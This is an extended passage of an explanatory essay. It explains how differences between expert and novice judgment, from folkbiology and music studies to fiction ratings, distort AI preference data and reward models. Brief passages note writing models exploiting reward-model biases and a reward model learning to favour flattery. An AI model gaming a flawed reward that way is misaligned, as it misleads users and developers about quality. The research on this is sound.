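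The Menominee anglers' interest in ecology doesn't seem to come from experience, because in follow-up work less expert Menominee anglers gave ecological reasons about as often as the experts did. Among majority-culture anglers, the less expert gave fewer taxonomic reasons (41%) and more goal-related ones (43%) than the experts did. So the two communities differed substantially despite their shared practice, and the goals hypothesis alone doesn't explain that difference.

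A comparison with science would have missed this difference entirely. The correlation between a group's average sort and the scientific taxonomy was 0.62 for the majority-culture experts and 0.60 for the Menominee. But two groups can be equally close to a standard without being close to each other. If their correlations with the standard are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the groups can lie anywhere in the range

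$$r_1r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If the two groups' correlations with science are 0.62 and 0.60, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about −0.26 to almost exactly 1. The anglers were much more alike than the lower end would suggest, but that couldn't be inferred from the two correlations with science. Likewise, when researchers score a crowd and a panel of specialists against one answer key, similar scores don't establish that the two groups made the same judgments.

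### Knowledge that doesn't come to mind

Medin and colleagues then tested whether the majority-culture experts lacked ecological knowledge or simply hadn't used it. In a second experiment, they asked 15 people from each group how each of 21 species affected every other, which meant covering 420 possible relations in about an hour. The Menominee reported 62% of them and the majority-culture experts 46%. The groups reported similar numbers of simple food-chain relations, such as one fish eating another. The gap came largely from relations that ran both ways. For example, majority-culture experts were likely to say that northern pike eat walleye, but not to mention that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

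The researchers found no reliable difference between the communities when they asked people directly to group fish that share a habitat. They also repeated 34 of the pairs, allowing about 30 seconds for each instead of six to ten. The majority-culture average rose from 17.3 relations to 29.3, while the Menominee average rose only from 28.3 to 32.6, and the difference between the groups was no longer reliable.

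Medin and colleagues conclude that the two groups knew much the same things but organised them differently, so different facts came to mind first. The evidence fits that account, but with groups of 14 the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The slower interviews also took place about a year after the fast ones, with somewhat different people.

If the conclusion is right, an open-ended sort shows how a person groups things by default, and clear instructions can get them to group things another way. Instructions might do the same for people who rate AI outputs, but only if they already have the relevant knowledge. A layperson who doesn't know the legal principles can't group answers by them, even when asked to.

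### The same groups for different reasons

People can also produce identical groups from different features. Medin and colleagues give the example of the woodtick, a parasite whose category of suitable hosts corresponds closely to the human category "mammal". People recognise mammals by their appearance or by facts such as live birth, while the tick responds to butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off. The match holds as long as the tick meets only ordinary animals, but it would presumably also respond to a cloth soaked in butyric acid, which people would not call a mammal.

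Boster describes a human version that is in effect an odd-one-out task. Three people compare a gull, a jay and a cardinal, and all pick the gull. One has noticed its webbed feet, another its long beak, and the third its lack of a crest. They agree because the gull happens to differ from the other two birds in all three features. If the next set included a gull-like bird with a crest, they might disagree.

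In 1989, Boster and D'Andrade tested whether agreement about birds was accidental in this way. They took 16 measurements of size and colour from each specimen and worked out which ones best accounted for how each group of people sorted the birds. The Awajún, the Wambis, undergraduates and scientists all relied on the same features, and all used different features for songbirds than for other birds. So people who sort the same way sometimes do so because they perceive the specimens in the same way.

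The evidence on mammals points the other way. López and colleagues compared University of Michigan undergraduates with the Itza' Maya, an indigenous people of lowland Guatemala who know the local forest well. Each group sorted its own local mammals, and both groups matched the scientific taxonomy fairly well. However, the students relied heavily on size, while the Itza' used a wider range of physical and ecological features. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) report in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* that many Itza' put monkeys with other climbing mammals and kept the otter apart because it lives in water.

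### Using groups to make predictions

These differences matter most when people have to reason about something new. In 2003, Shafto and Coley studied this with commercial fishermen as experts and undergraduates as novices. The two groups had agreed substantially when sorting marine creatures. The researchers then told them that two creatures shared either an unspecified property or an unfamiliar disease, and asked which other creatures would have it too.

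In *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, Coley, Shafto and colleagues report that the novices answered both questions by similarity. The fishermen did the same for the unspecified property, but for the disease they also used their knowledge of what eats what. They were especially likely to extend the disease to predators of the infected creature, but not to its prey. This asymmetry is good evidence that they were reasoning about how an animal can catch a disease by eating a sick one. If they had relied on a general association between predators and prey, they would have extended the disease to prey as well.

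A sorting task alone would therefore have made the novices look like adequate substitutes for the fishermen. They would have been adequate for questions about the unspecified property and failed only on questions that required knowledge of food chains.

López and colleagues had found a larger difference with another disease question. They told people that one disease affected two similar mammals and another affected two dissimilar ones, and asked which disease all the other mammals were likely to have. A disease found in wolves and deer, for example, seems more general than one found in wolves and coyotes. The Michigan students chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 96% of the time, and the Itza' chose it less than 40% of the time. One Itza' participant chose a disease of rats and mice over one of tapirs and squirrels because she thought tapirs and squirrels would catch the same disease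 only if something like a bat bit them both.

The Itza' understood the general value of a varied sample. When asked how to check several bags of corn, they preferred to see cobs from two different bags. But comparing the two groups can't show that knowledge of mammals caused the difference. Medin and Atran point out in *The Native Mind* that the groups also differed in age, education, literacy, livelihood and language.

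Proffitt, Coley and Medin therefore gave similar questions to American tree experts. As a group, the experts did not choose the dissimilar pair significantly more often than chance, and they cited causes or ecology in 56% of their explanations. But the occupations differed widely. Coley and colleagues reported in 1996 that taxonomists chose the dissimilar pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and parks workers only 27%. In one question, one disease affected white pine and weeping willow, and the other affected two kinds of birch. Almost all the parks workers chose the birch disease, often explaining that birches fall ill easily and are widely planted, so the disease would have more chances to spread.

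Parks workers had sorted trees more like taxonomists than landscapers had, but landscapers were closer to taxonomists on the disease questions. In a different reasoning task from the 1997 study, the landscapers' own groups didn't predict their inferences at all, and the parks workers' groups predicted them best. Evidently, someone who sorts trees by use can still reason with botanical groups.

Another experiment varied the subject matter instead of comparing different populations. Stepanova and Coley asked 186 undergraduates about either animals or alcoholic drinks, on the assumption that students knew more about drink. The students reasoned differently about an unknown chemical than about getting sick when the subject was alcohol, but not when it was animals. This supports the idea that familiarity makes people more sensitive to what a question is about. But the students relied on varied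 samples about equally often in both subjects, so familiarity didn't make them abandon similarity in general.

### Sorting trees and rating them

Lynch and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between how people group things and how they rate them. The 24 tree experts and 20 undergraduates rated how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was. A standard theory of categories holds that the best examples are those most similar to the other members. The researchers tested this using the experts' sorts and found that average similarity didn't determine either group's ratings.

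The experts rated tall trees as the best examples and weedy ones as the worst, whereas the undergraduates favoured species whose names they knew. The undergraduates ranked the Amur maple first of the 48, perhaps because they recognised the word "maple", while the experts ranked this small tree 46th. Rating trees as examples is quite different from rating answers to questions, but if experts' sorts can't predict even this simple rating, it would be risky to infer how raters group AI outputs from their scores.

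### Composers and time pressure

Baraff and Coley looked for similar effects in music, where visible features help little. Their experts were musicians and composers from the Boston area, and their novices lacked extensive musical training. In the first task, 12 people from each group sorted cards naming 25 composers, from Beethoven to Bob Dylan, by style of composition.

The researchers used these sorts to write 24 arguments about an invented "technique X". An argument counted as strong if the composers' similarities supported it, as in "Beethoven and Bach use technique X, so Mozart probably does too". The same conclusion drawn from Bob Marley and John Lennon counted as weak. Participants rated each argument from 1 (weak) to 7 (strong). In the unhurried version, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In the hurried version, different participants waited only three seconds and were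 told to answer as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Each version had 12 novices and 11 experts.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, unhurried | 4.45 | 2.80 | 1.65 |
| Experts, unhurried | 4.18 | 3.53 | 0.65 |
| Novices, hurried | 4.02 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| Experts, hurried | 4.24 | 3.02 | 1.22 |

Without time pressure, the novices clearly preferred the strong arguments, while the experts' smaller preference was not statistically significant. The experts also took longer to answer. One expert explained that Mozart and Bon Jovi are more alike than they seem because both use strong beats, while Mozart and Debussy differ because Debussy's rhythm is freer. Coley and colleagues conclude that experts use such specific comparisons when they have time and rely on general similarity when they don't.

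The evidence that hurrying changed the experts is stronger than the evidence that it left novices unchanged. The experts' difference grew by 0.57, a significant change. The novices' difference shrank by 0.63, which is slightly larger but was not significant, and such contrasts are unreliable in groups this small. The experiment also doesn't show that the experts reasoned better with more time, because technique X doesn't exist and the arguments have no correct ratings.

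The hurried groups' average ratings differed by only 0.22 for strong arguments and 0.02 for weak ones, so a researcher who had run only that version might have concluded that musical expertise made no difference. If specialists rate AI outputs under similar time pressure, their agreement with a crowd could partly reflect a lack of time to use what they know.

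## How a difference in grouping distorts preference ratings

The sorting experiments can't show how much a difference in grouping would change preference comparisons. A numerical model can illustrate how the effect might work, but its numbers don't estimate how real raters behave.

In 85 of 100 comparisons, the answer with the better surface features also has the right deep structure. The other 15 are conflict cases, like the one about Schrödinger's cat, where the wrong answer looks better. Experts always choose the answer with the right deep structure. Each novice chooses the answer with the better surface features 80% of the time, independently of the other novices.

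A novice who groups answers by appearance might see the longer cat answer as another thorough explanation, while a physicist groups it with other answers that confuse superposition with entanglement. But the model shows what happens when raters rely on surface features for any reason, so its numbers would be the same if novices noticed the confusion but cared more about thoroughness.

### Agreement with experts

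A single novice agrees with the experts on 80% of the 85 comparisons without a conflict and on 20% of the 15 with one. Overall agreement is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71.

If five novices vote, the majority follows surface features whenever at least three of them do. The probability of that is

$$m = 0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.942$$

Agreement with the experts is then 0.85 × 0.942 + 0.15 × 0.058 ≈ 0.81. In a very large crowd, the majority almost always follows surface features, so agreement approaches 0.85.

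| | All 100 comparisons | 85 without a conflict | 15 conflict cases | Kappa, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One novice | 71% | 80% | 20% | 0.42 |
| Majority of five | 81% | 94% | 6% | 0.62 |
| Very large crowd | 85% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

The kappas are based on balanced labels, with the better answer appearing first in half the comparisons. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the crowd's kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Researchers often call that "substantial" agreement, but the crowd disagrees with the experts on every conflict case. Adding raters increased overall agreement with the experts but reduced it on these cases.

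### Independent and shared errors

This result seems to contradict Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that if each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The novices are right 71% of the time and don't influence each other, but their majority is never right more than 85% of the time.

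Novices' errors are correlated even though they choose separately. A novice gets 29 of the 100 comparisons wrong on average, and 12 of those 29 are conflict cases. A comparison that one novice gets wrong is therefore more likely than average to be a conflict case, which raises the chance that a second novice also gets it wrong from 29% to 45%. Pooling removes errors that differ from one novice to the next, but not an error that most novices make on the same comparison.

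Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give a similar example in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. At the end of 2007, a government asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming and prevents them from talking to each other. If they all rely on the same figures, and those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. In the numerical model, larger groups do better on the 100 comparisons as a whole, but not on the conflict cases.

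AI judges also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, concludes that consensus protects better against independent noise than against shared failures.

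There is also some evidence that human raters share errors. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two sets of AI ratings, average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' errors had cancelled out, the average should have barely moved. But people who click near the middle of the scale without much thought could also shift an average, so this doesn't show that the inconsistent raters relied on the same surface features.

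### What shared errors do to training

Pooling also changes which errors end up in the training data. Of the single novice's 29 errors, 17 go against surface features and 12 favour them. The very large crowd makes only 15 errors, but all of them favour surface features.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much difference this kind of pattern can make. They had a small language model answer maths problems, marked each answer right or wrong, and reversed some of the marks. They then estimated whether training on these marks would change the model in the same direction as training on correct ones, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

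Reversing about 20% of the marks at random gave an estimate of 1.01 (sampling error can push it slightly above 1). Reversing the same share by a rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, gave 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the marks, the estimate was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly in the wrong direction.

Random errors mostly weaken the signal. If 20% of the marks are wrong, they cancel out another 20% that are right, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average. Errors that follow a rule all reinforce the same wrong habit, so they add up across problems.

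The length rule was probably much harsher than most real biases. An existing reward model, which had learned preferences of its own, still reached 0.98 in the same test. These figures also cover a single training step, and small deviations in the same direction could add up over many.

A developer can't avoid shared errors by collecting one judgment per comparison instead of a majority vote, because fitting the reward model also pools the raters. In the numerical model, novices choose the answer with the better surface features 80% of the time, whatever its deep structure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit gives that answer a lead of w points, where

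$$\sigma(w) = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The reward model gives deep structure no weight because it made no difference to the novices' choices. With enough data, the model always ranks the answer with the better surface features higher. Its rankings therefore match the experts' on 85% of comparisons but on none of the conflict cases, the same result as for the very large crowd.

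### When half the cases conflict

If c is the share of conflict cases and m is the probability that the majority follows surface features, agreement with the experts is

$$A = (1-c)\,m + c\,(1-m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2c)\left(m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When half the cases conflict, the term 1 − 2c is zero, so one novice, five novices and a very large crowd all agree with the experts 50% of the time, and kappa is zero. When more than half conflict, adding raters lowers overall agreement with the experts. With 60 conflict cases in 100, one novice agrees with the experts 44% of the time and a very large crowd 40%.

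Training a writing model against a reward model can raise the share of conflict cases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this kind of training approximates:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x, β controls how strongly the reward influences training, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward model mentioned earlier scored the long, wrong cat answer 0.18 points above the short, correct one. If a writing model was equally likely to produce either answer before training, training with β = 10 would make the wrong answer about 6 times as likely as the correct one (e^1.8 ≈ 6).

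Suppose training makes every answer longer and better formatted but no more accurate, and raters compare the new model's answers with the old model's. Among the comparisons where exactly one answer is correct, each model is right in half. Surface features always favour the new model, so the comparisons where the old model is right are conflict cases. A single novice would choose the new model 80% of the time, and a very large crowd would choose it every time.

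The share of conflict cases doesn't rise in every kind of comparison. If raters compare two answers from the new model, both may be equally long and well formatted, so surface features wouldn't distinguish them. Novices who can judge only by those features would have to guess, and would agree with the experts about half the time.

### When the problem disappears

If no cases conflict, the very large crowd of novices agrees with the experts completely, even though the novices know nothing about deep structure. In such a field, a developer could safely use novices if it hired enough of them.

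The problem also disappears if enough of the crowd has the relevant knowledge. Suppose a share k of the raters follow deep structure like the experts, and the rest behave like the novices above. A very large crowd gets conflict cases right when

$$k + 0.2(1-k) > 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k > 0.375$$

So a large crowd needs only slightly more than three knowledgeable raters in eight for its majority vote to be right on a conflict case. If a quarter of the raters are knowledgeable, only 40% of judgments are right, and the majority vote is wrong. The same threshold applies when a developer assigns comparisons to experts and novices at random and fits a reward model to their choices. Unless experts make more than 37.5% of the judgments, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher in every conflict case.

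The threshold is sharp because the model treats all conflict cases as equally hard. In practice, novices would probably recognise some errors more easily than others. A large crowd would then get right only the conflict cases that most novices judge correctly.

Using novices who rely on different surface features may help, but less than one might expect. Suppose a third of them go by length, a third by formatting and a third by tone, and the wrong answer is longer but the two answers are otherwise alike. If the raters who go by length are right 20% of the time and the others guess, average accuracy is 40%, and the majority of a large crowd will still choose the wrong answer. The crowd does better than chance only if enough novices rely on features that favour the correct answer.

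The problem is harder to detect if experts also make mistakes. Suppose each expert departs from deep structure 10% of the time, independently. Two experts then agree on 82% of comparisons, and the very large crowd agrees with an expert on 78%. A researcher might conclude that the crowd is nearly as good as a second expert, even though it still chooses the wrong answer in every conflict case.

### Surface biases that raters may not have caused

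Real reward models rely on surface features, but this isn't good evidence that their raters did. In their test, Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the human majority chose it 33.7% of the time.

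If the reward models' biases came only from raters' tastes, people in this test should have shown similar biases. They did for formatting, choosing the more structured version about as often as the reward models scored it higher, which was 89.5% of the time. Structured answers also beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time in the reward models' training data. Raters' tastes may therefore explain the bias towards lists, but they explain the biases towards length and jargon less convincingly.

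The human figure comes only partly from novices. Paid workers on Prolific judged four of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge. The workers may also have resisted surface features better than raters doing ordinary work, because they had to justify each choice and the exaggerated features were easy to notice.

The numerical model suggests how a reward model could acquire a bias its raters lack. Suppose experts label all 100 comparisons perfectly. The answer with the better surface features still wins 85 of them, because it is usually the correct one. A reward model that can detect length but can't evaluate the physics will learn to score longer answers higher, and will get every conflict case wrong. It would produce the same results as a reward model trained on novices' choices. Replacing novices with experts would therefore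 help only if the data also included more conflict cases or the model became better at recognising deep structure.

Some biases come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models with identical data and procedures, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models showed the same split before any preference training. These differences concern values rather than surface features, but raters can't have caused them, because both sets of reward models learned from the same ratings.

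Biases can also appear without any human ratings. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that Gemma made while following written principles. The principles discouraged flattery, yet the reward model learned to score flattering answers higher.

### Correcting the shortcuts

Because that reward model scores answers on a list of named behaviours, anyone can see how much credit it gives for each, and the developer can forbid positive credit for flattery. The list also makes it harder for the model to learn a bias towards something that isn't on it. The same bias would be much harder to find in an ordinary reward model, which gives only a total score.

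Another approach is to change how much each training pair counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each of about 74,500 pairs affected a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, the crossed set built by Liu and colleagues. They gave more weight to pairs that reduced errors on conflict cases, reversed the labels of about 5% of pairs, and retrained the model.

| Which answer has the richer style? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
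|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The incorrect one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The original reward model got 42% of conflict cases right, while the invented crowd got none, but its overall score would also be high despite its poor accuracy on these cases. It would score about 81% on a test with 85 comparisons where style favours the correct answer and 15 where it favours the incorrect one. For ordinary chat questions, its accuracy on conflict cases was only 29.9%, and the correction raised this to 65.9%.

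However, the corrected model would score only 71% on the same mixture. If we ignore comparisons where the styles match, the correction improves overall accuracy only when more than about half the cases conflict. Wang and colleagues also tried a gentler version, which would break even when about 35% of cases conflict. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy, because a writing model trained with a reward model tends to produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

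The correction had side effects and didn't work everywhere. Accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on safety questions that the model should answer, when the correct answer also had the richer style. On conflict cases about computer code, accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%. The reward model also chose the correct code only about half the time when the styles matched, so it seems to have had little ability to judge code by anything but style. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to design the correction and to test it, which may make the results look better than they should. On a different benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

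Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to correct several shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, penalises a reward model when its scores follow features such as length, variety of vocabulary or flattery. On RM-Bench answers, the scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. But accuracy was still 90.6% when style favoured the correct answer and 46.9% when it favoured the incorrect one. This may be because RM-Bench also varies formatting, which PRISM didn't penalise. If so, removing the known shortcuts may leave the reward model relying on other shortcuts.

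Adding conflict cases to the training data has mixed effects too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added them, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by about four points each for lists and flattery, though those increases could be due to chance. Before the correction, the reward models had scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery somewhat less favorably, so discouraging these features moved the models further from human preferences.

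### Reward models on unfamiliar data

A reward model that relies on dataset-specific features may do well on held-out comparisons from the same dataset but fail elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on one dataset's original labels, used it to label more comparisons, and trained a larger model on those. They then tested the larger model on the other datasets in the same category.

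Success on one dataset didn't guarantee success on the others. One large model, trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3, beat its small teacher by 0.33 percentage points on new comparisons from HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 points on a second dataset, but did 2.61 points worse than the teacher on a third. This happened even with ANCHOR, the method that gave the best overall results of those tested. ANCHOR keeps a model's internal representations close to those it had before preference training.

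With ordinary training, the large models fell an average of 1.01 points short of the estimated ceiling on the dataset they were trained on and 6.37 points short on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.37 points to the small models' weaker labels, and most of the loss persisted with the original labels.

The weak labellers in this experiment were small AI models, not novice people, and the datasets differed in their questions, answer styles and rating instructions all at once. The results therefore can't show how much better a reward model would transfer if experts had rated its training data. But they suggest that better labels on one dataset may not be enough, and that a developer should also test the reward model on the kinds of questions it will score.

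## Fiction: general readers and trained writers

It is harder to say who is right about fiction than in the numerical model, where the experts were right by definition. Published studies have found conflicting results on whether readers prefer stories by people or by AI. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) suspected that the results differed because the studies had recruited different kinds of readers.

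### Five datasets and 101 readers

Marco and colleagues combined five published datasets, in which 101 readers had scored 1,471 stories by people and AI models. They counted literary professionals, such as critics, authors and professors, as experts.

| Readers | What they read | How often they favoured AI |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | 122 film synopses of about 80 words | 57.6% |
| 10 crowd workers | 1,056 stories written from short prompts | – |
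| 10 creative-writing students | 65 comic stories on one theme | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | 180 film synopses of about 600 words | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | 48 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | 2.2% |

They then built a separate statistical model of each reader's preferences:

1. Software measured 17 features of every story, including average sentence length, range of vocabulary, changes of mood and the number of different rhetorical devices.
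2. For each reader, the researchers added up the scores given to each story and listed every pair in which one story had scored higher than the other.
3. They subtracted one story's features from the other's and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict from the differences which story the reader preferred.
4. They calculated how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions, which gave 17 weights per reader.
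5. They used a standard clustering method to divide the readers into two groups with similar weights, without using any information about the readers' backgrounds.

The clusters nevertheless matched those backgrounds fairly well. One contained most of the business students and crowd workers, whose forests relied more on sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability. Marco and colleagues call this profile surface-focused. The other contained most of the critics and professional writers, whose forests relied more on the mix of themes, changes of mood, rhetorical devices and variation in sentence length. They call this profile holistic. The creative-writing students were split between the two clusters.

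The match wasn't perfect. Marco and colleagues write that each kind of reader fell "predominantly" or "largely" into one cluster, but give no counts in the text. They also plot how accurately the forests predicted new pairs without stating the figures, and report only that the forests did better than logistic regression, a simpler method. The accuracy matters because a forest's weights reveal little about a reader whose choices it can't predict. Some forests also had little data to learn from, because each creative-writing student had rated only 13 stories, which make at most 78 pairs.

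Raters with a surface-focused profile don't necessarily prefer AI writing, either. Most of the crowd workers had that profile, yet they scored human stories above AI stories on every criterion, probably because the AI stories came from GPT-2 and other early models. The creative-writing students favoured AI in only 23% of comparisons, but those comparisons covered GPT-4 and 11 other models, many of them much weaker. They gave GPT-4 higher average scores than they gave the human writers. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), the original analysis of those ratings, found that the human writers outscored every model only on creativity, and that their lead over the best three models was too small to rule out chance.

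### From feature weights to groupings

Nobody asked these readers which stories were alike. Their ratings don't reveal how they would group the stories, because people who group stories identically may still rate them differently. Among the tree experts, too, sorts did not predict ratings.

The weights also show only how much a feature matters to a reader, not whether the reader prefers more or less of it. A reader who always prefers long sentences and one who always prefers short ones could have identical weights and land in the same cluster. Marco and colleagues inferred the direction of each group's preferences from the average features of the stories it tended to favour.

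The profile names can also mislead. The "holistic" readers' forests relied on variation in sentence length, which software measures as easily as average sentence length. Both profiles consist entirely of features a program can calculate, so the holistic one isn't necessarily closer to deep structure.

A bigger problem is that novices and experts never rated the same stories, because no dataset included both groups. The short synopses that the business students rated contained an average of 1.7 kinds of rhetorical device when a person had written them and 0.7 when AI had. The longer synopses that the literary experts rated contained about eight. The students therefore had little rhetorical variety to reward, even if they would have enjoyed it.

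The choice of texts could also have produced some of the experts' weights. In the set of 180 synopses, GPT-4's were far more cheerful than the novelist Patricio Pron's, averaging 0.78 on the measure of mood against his 0.05. A forest could therefore use cheerfulness to predict that an expert would reject GPT-4's synopses, even if the expert actually disliked their clichés. The measure of vocabulary range, one of the features that define the surface-focused profile, also looks faulty. It divides one count by another and should never be negative, but the students' synopses have negative average scores.

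*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) largely avoided the problem of different texts. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 AI models for five-sentence stories containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two experts rated all 431 usable stories, and 96 novices recruited online rated 273 of them. The novices found the AI stories more creative than the human ones, but the experts didn't. The novices' ratings correlated with the complexity of the language, including the number of words, while the experts' ratings correlated with the complexity of the meaning.

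That is roughly the contrast Marco and colleagues describe, and this time the choice of stories explains little of it. But the two experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so their pattern could reflect only their personal tastes.

Another comparison fits the contrast less well. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to count original phrases and ill-fitting phrases in pairs of texts. Expert writers tended to choose the text with more original phrases, and an online crowd possibly did too. Only the crowd tended to reject texts with more ill-fitting phrases, though one might have expected these to bother the experts more. But the two groups again read different texts, and GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that professional writers considered ill-fitting.

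### The same excerpts, judged by both groups

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which experts and novices judged the same pairs. The experts were 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The novices were 516 college-educated general readers from the US and the UK.

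The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. Three of the writers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who had written what, and no writer judged their own work. They chose which excerpt was better written and, in a separate question that included the author's original passage, which was closer to it in style.

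In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the books of 30 of the authors, making a separate model for each author.

They report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1−p), while the human excerpt's odds are (1−p)/p. Dividing the first by the second gives

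$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, though it could be misread as one time in nine. The formula also reproduces the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for the fine-tuned models. The table gives each odds ratio with the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

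| | Trained writers | General readers | Kappa, writers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary prompting, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Under ordinary prompting, the trained writers clearly preferred the human excerpts on both style and quality. The general readers were evenly divided on style and leaned towards the AI excerpts on quality. They also disagreed with each other about individual pairs almost as much as if they had chosen at random. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers required written reasons and excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their reasons.

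Pooling the ratings would amplify this weak preference, just as it amplifies errors that raters share. If each general reader independently had a 57% chance of choosing the AI text in every pair, the majority of 19 readers would choose it nearly three-quarters of the time.

### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the written reasons of the 28 writers with those of 131 general readers in the same experiment. The general readers tended to praise excerpts that flowed well or were easy to follow. The writers gave longer explanations, quoted more phrases, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery. One general reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing very long sentences.

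These reasons are better evidence of what readers noticed than the forest weights are, but they partly reflect the instructions. The page that asked about quality told everyone to consider coherence, "natural and smooth writing" and effectiveness. A general reader who praised an excerpt for flowing well was doing what the researchers had asked. The writers may have differed by adding criteria of their own.

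### Training on an author's books

After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, and the gap between them on quality shrank from about 31 percentage points to 12. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared majority votes, the remaining gap was not statistically significant, but it was significant in the larger set of individual judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the removal of habits typical of AI writing. Detection software flagged 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers liked an excerpt less when the software rated it as more likely to be AI, while the rating made much less difference to general readers. But clichés accounted for only 16% of the effect on the writers, and most of it remains unexplained.

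The two conditions also differed in other ways. The first used three models and 50 authors, while the second used one model and 30 authors, with a single AI excerpt for each author. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts, but they don't describe doing this for the human ones. The reversal is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, but they make its exact size uncertain.

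### Whether trained readers are authorities on taste

One objection to treating the writers as experts is that there is no expert standard for taste. Unlike a lawyer, who can show a layperson that an answer misstates the law, a critic can't prove that a reader didn't enjoy a story. On this view, trained writers and general readers are just two audiences, much as landscapers and taxonomists sort trees for different purposes. Nor could anyone say which comparisons are conflict cases, because that requires agreement on what counts as the right deep structure.

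The writers' agreement with each other doesn't refute this, because they may have been recognising a house style. They had attended similar programmes and were judging imitations written by their peers. In interviews after the experiment, one writer compared the sameness of AI writing to the sameness that MFA programmes encourage.

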